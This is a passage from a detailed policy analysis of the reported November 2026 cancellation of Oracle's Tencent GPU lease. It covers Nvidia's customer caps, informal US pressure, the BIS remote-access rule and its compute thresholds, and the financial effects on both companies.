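- **A purchase option.** Equipment leases often let the customer buy the machines at the end. An option like that would have made the deal much closer to a sale. Tencent would probably have needed a US licence to use it, so it may have been worth little.

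- **Refunds.** The most valuable missing clause would settle who keeps the unused part of the advance if government action stops the service. It might also provide for compensation, or let Oracle offer chips in another country instead.

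## The cancellation reported on 4 November 2026 and what followed

Five weeks after the lease became public, the Financial Times reported that Oracle had cancelled it. No published account gives the date of the cancellation, and most of the dates below are those of news reports.

### Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers

On 3 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling its data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) places this in the context of Washington's growing pressure on cloud access to American chips. Nvidia's sales teams and regional offices passed the requirement on orally to customers worldwide, without an official document, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026). Radar Digital's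 *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026) adds that the limit applied to new contracts and that it was unclear how binding it was.

It is also unclear what Nvidia was measuring. The first accounts referred to services, Stan wrote of capacity a day later, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, described a revenue threshold. These measures can give different results. For example, if a provider rents its 4,000 newest chips to Chinese customers at $3 an hour and its other 6,000 to everyone else at $1.50, Chinese customers use 40% of its capacity but bring in 57% of its revenue.

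The Tencent lease would probably have stayed within the limit if Nvidia applied it to Oracle as a whole. Oracle had delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to customers in little more than three months that summer, so Tencent's 100,000 would have been well under half of Oracle's chips, although ByteDance's unknown share would have added to that. If Nvidia applied the limit to each site, the lease might have exceeded it, because Tencent might have had a whole data centre to itself. Nobody has reported that Nvidia's limit influenced Oracle's decision.

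### The report of 4 November

The next day the Financial Times reported that US officials had approached Oracle with concerns about the deal and that Oracle had cancelled it. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter, and EconoTimes said there were two. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not answer Reuters' requests for comment, according to the Reuters text in Business Standard.

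The published accounts do not identify the officials or their department, or specify what the officials asked for or whether they made threats. "Raised concerns" could describe a single phone call or a demand with consequences attached. The Financial Times attributed the outcome to pressure from the Trump administration, and no one has reported more about the exchange.

The evidence favours a signed contract, although some outlets called the deal "proposed" after the cancellation was reported, as if Oracle had only dropped a plan. The Financial Times reported on 30 September that Tencent had signed, and Reuters wrote on 4 November that Oracle had cancelled a "contract" and that Tencent "had agreed to a five-year lease". In Business Standard, "proposed" appears only in the summary under the headline. According to a note at the foot of the page, the newspaper's staff may have reworked only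 the headline and picture of the syndicated report, so an editor may well have added the word. TechNode's *Oracle reportedly cancels $7 billion Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure* (2026) also describes a cancelled five-year agreement.

EconoTimes used "proposed" in both its headline and its text. It may have meant that Tencent had not yet started using the chips, which is possible even after signing a contract. "Signed, then cancelled" is the better description, as long as it doesn't imply that Oracle had delivered anything.

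### Pressure from Guangdong

The same Financial Times article reported Chinese pressure on Tencent. Senior officials from Guangdong, the province where Tencent is based, visited the company and asked it to support Chinese-made chips. Stan described this as pressure from Beijing, and other summaries could easily lead readers to think the central government had examined the lease and objected to it.

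The visitors were provincial officials, and no account mentions whether they discussed Oracle or whether they came before or after the US officials intervened. They may have been passing on national policy, since Beijing had been limiting purchases of Nvidia chips for months. Guangdong also had its own reasons to promote Chinese chips, because Huawei, the best-known Chinese maker of AI chips, is based in Shenzhen, like Tencent.

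Beijing's own curbs on advanced chips may have caused part of the confusion, but they applied to chips entering China, and a rental in Malaysia brought none in. Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad for years without any reported order from Beijing to stop.

Later in the month, China threatened countermeasures when the United States restricted the rentals by regulation (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). This also counts against the idea that Beijing wanted the rentals to end, though not conclusively, because governments often protest against foreign restrictions that suit them. There is no evidence that Tencent wanted to leave the deal or that anyone in China made it leave, though the visits may have made Tencent less inclined to fight for the lease.

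### What power Washington used

No account of the cancellation mentions a letter, an order or a rule. BIS published a rule on remote access 12 days later, but the rental was probably lawful under the rules in force when Oracle cancelled.

BIS can act against a single company without changing the published rules. Several sections of the export regulations allow it to tell a company that a particular shipment or activity needs a licence because of the risk of a restricted use. Exporters call this an "is-informed" letter. Officials may give the notice orally, but they must confirm it in writing within two working days. The company then has to apply for a licence or stop. BIS does not normally publish the letters, so the public learns of them when a company tells its investors.

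Nvidia has received several such notices. In August 2022 the US government told it that the A100 and H100 needed a licence for export to China, six weeks before BIS published the rule that applied to everyone. In April 2025 another notice imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia warned investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion.

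A letter to stop the Oracle lease would have been harder to justify than the letters to Nvidia, which concerned shipments of chips to China, and those are plainly exports. Before 19 November, BIS did not treat logging in from Shenzhen as an export. A letter could have required a licence for new shipments of chips to Oracle's sites for Tencent's use, or perhaps for handing over chips already there, if BIS was willing to treat that as a transfer within the country. It could also have covered support by Oracle's American engineers. In each case BIS would have had to identify a restricted use, such as military intelligence, and training a commercial chatbot is not one. The Defense Department's listing of Tencent as a Chinese military company would have strengthened BIS's argument but not settled it.

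On the public evidence, Oracle gave way to informal pressure. It may have received a letter that nobody has reported, but the companies' silence is consistent with either a letter or an ordinary conversation.

Officials would not have needed to threaten Oracle explicitly, because it would have had a lot to lose by refusing a request, even if it was confident that the law was on its side. BIS could at any time have withdrawn the enforcement promises that let Oracle ship chips to Malaysia and Indonesia and keep them running there. Oracle also sells software and cloud services to the US government.

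### Whether officials should have stopped the deal this way

Timing is the best argument for what the officials did. A rule issued after the first training runs would have come too late for the models Tencent had already trained on Oracle's chips, which would stay in China whatever BIS decided. The lease would also have committed 100,000 chips for five years. Stopping it before delivery was cheaper for both companies than stopping it halfway through, when engineers would have been relying on the cluster and Oracle would have spent the advance.

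Approaching one company about one very large contract also doesn't affect other customers, and it avoids the risks of drafting a general rule. BIS had to write its rule for data centres worldwide, with exemptions and a threshold, and law firms immediately found problems in it. That rule came after the approach to the company and would have required a licence for the same rental, so a defender can say that the officials only brought forward a result that was coming anyway.

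That last point is overstated. The rule provides for case-by-case review, and it gives data centres that were already serving Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence. BIS might have refused Oracle a licence, or granted one with conditions, such as limiting Tencent to certain uses of the chips. Under informal pressure, neither company had an application to make or a decision to contest.

Providers also can no longer be sure that the government will accept a lease that the published rules allow. The officials gave no public reason for objecting to Tencent's. It was nearly three times the size of ByteDance's 36,000-chip cluster in Malaysia, and the provider was an American company, which the government could easily pressure. Either could be a sensible reason, but without a stated one, nobody can tell whether officials would treat a smaller or less publicised contract the same way. Companies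 with friends in the administration might also expect more lenient treatment.

A formal letter would have solved only some of these problems. It would also have been private, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review. But in a letter BIS gives a legal ground, and the company can then apply for a licence. The provider can also show the letter to its customer. Without one, Oracle may have exposed itself to a legal claim from Tencent, because its standard terms cover a refused licence more clearly than informal pressure.

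BIS could have sent a letter within days, and should have if it had grounds for one. If it had no grounds, officials got a result that the regulations did not yet allow them to require. The urgency of the case is a reason to write the rule faster, and by November the government evidently had a draft close to publication.

### The remote-access rule of 16 November

The Commerce Department released the rule in mid-November, and it took effect on the 19th. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, had never seen another BIS rule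 that BIS did not write. The officials who approached Oracle may therefore also have come from outside BIS, though nobody has reported this.

The rule was probably not a response to the Oracle lease, since a Korean newspaper reported that it was in preparation in August, before the lease became public. Nvidia was also in trouble over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia's chips. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress.

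*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* finds that the new rule narrows BIS's old position on remote computing without fully overturning it. The rule controls the chips instead of the login:

1. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies covered by the existing headquarters test, such as Tencent.

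2. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the score BIS uses for single chips, added up over all the chips in question. Data centres that share work over a network as one system count together.

3. If a data centre already has its chips and later starts supplying that much to such companies, the change counts as a transfer and needs a licence too.

4. A data centre that was already doing so before the rule must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

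A data centre reaches the 12 million threshold with 758 H200s or 334 B200s. The leased chips would have totalled about 132 times the threshold if they were all H200s, or about 300 times if they were all B200s. Splitting them among several sites would not have kept each site below the threshold, because even with H200s Oracle would have needed more than 130 separate data centres with no links between them.

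The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so Oracle can keep equipping its sites in Batam and Johor, but it can't rent much of them to Tencent without a licence.

The one exemption from the licence requirement that Tencent could use covers commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or posts to show each user. Tencent runs such systems for its social media and advertising, but it had put training larger language models first. A provider would also have to check that a customer with thousands of chips was using them only for recommendations, which is difficult for a company like Oracle that does not ordinarily monitor its customers' software.

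The rule achieves much of what supporters of the Remote Access Security Act wanted, without waiting for the Senate. It is easier to undo than a statute, because a later administration can withdraw it, as this one withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS was still accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggested that companies comment on the threshold and the method of adding up data centres.

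### Chip sellers, lenders and landlords

On 26 November CNBC reported, citing two people, that companies selling Nvidia chips had told neoclouds they would not supply them if any of the capacity was for Chinese customers. This was much stricter than Nvidia's own 49% limit, and stricter than the rule, which allows small rentals and leaves room for licences. Stan relayed that thousands of B300s had come up for sale since the rule took effect, many originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Data centres in Asia were seeking American customers instead, and rents for the B300 had fallen by about 7% in a month.

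Banks also became cautious. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 25 November that lenders had slowed or paused loans for projects serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Four loans together worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or a lack of lenders, and banks were asking for clauses on export controls before they would lend. No project had been reported cancelled. ByteDance and Alibaba therefore seem to have kept their foreign rentals through November, unlike Tencent, whose Oracle lease was cancelled, but rentals above the threshold now depended on licences.

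Malaysia's government said data centres in the country must comply with the American rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021.

### What the cancellation cost Oracle

Oracle lost a contract worth an average of $1.4 billion a year and, perhaps more importantly, a $2.1 billion advance. It is not publicly known whether Tencent had paid the advance or Oracle has returned any of it. Oracle was raising money on poor terms that autumn. Stan reported that it had recently priced a $20 billion funding round with interest of up to 8.65%, and that its shares had roughly halved over the year. At 8.65%, borrowing $2.1 billion to replace the advance would cost about $180 million a year.

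It might earn more than that from other customers, because Tencent's price was so low. If the chips were H100s and Oracle could rent them all out again at 7% below the rate implied by Downing's October estimate, in line with the fall in B300 rents since then, it would earn nearly $900 million a year more than Tencent was to pay. Oracle would be unlikely to get that rate for five years, and it might need months to find customers while other data centres were looking for them too. Still, Oracle could profit from the cancellation if the chips already existed and demand held up.

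None of this could yet appear in Oracle's accounts, because its financial quarter ran from September to the end of November and it usually reports on that quarter in mid-December.

### Tencent's third-quarter results

Tencent published its July to September results on 18 November, the day before the rule took effect. Its capital expenditure was 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion), up 54% from the previous quarter, which brought the nine-month total to 166 billion yuan. JPMorgan's full-year estimate of 200 billion yuan, which had looked high in August, now left only 34 billion for the last quarter.

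The company again reported large prepayments for computing and said that some quarters may see reversals. Paying in advance reduces cash flow in the quarter of the payment and improves it later, when the company receives computing power it has already paid for. Because Tencent's prepayments are large and irregular, the second effect will outweigh the first in some quarters. This would explain the reversals without a refund, and no source links the remark to a refund following the news from Oracle.

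The dates also don't support a refund in these accounts, because the quarter ended on 30 September, the day the lease became public. If Oracle returned the money in October or November, the refund would first appear in the fourth-quarter results, which Tencent normally publishes in March. Even then it could be hard to identify, because a full refund of $2.1 billion (about 14 billion yuan) would be little more than a sixth of one quarter's capital expenditure and would reduce Tencent's prepayments just as an ordinary delivery does.

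### Replacing the capacity

No replacement for the 100,000 chips had become public by early December. Tencent had enough computing power to finish its next model, Hy4, because TechNode reported its launch on 4 November, the same day as the news of the cancellation. It is not known whether Tencent used any Oracle chips to develop the model.

Tencent's other foreign capacity was now at risk too, because the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. That includes the one near Osaka where Tencent had been using Datasection's Blackwell chips, even though Japan is a close American ally. If those 15,000 chips are B200s, they total 45 times the threshold. If Tencent still uses most of them, the data centre needs a licence by 17 February to continue the service.

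Tencent's remaining option was to use chips inside China. On 2 December Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) reported, citing four people, that the three companies were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. The Guangdong officials had asked Tencent to do this, but Reuters linked the change to the American restrictions. Only two months earlier the companies had been trying to order millions of Nvidia cards, so they were probably switching because they had to. Moving a budget does not guarantee the same amount of computing power, and Tencent would have to find room and electricity in China for chips that Oracle would have housed abroad.
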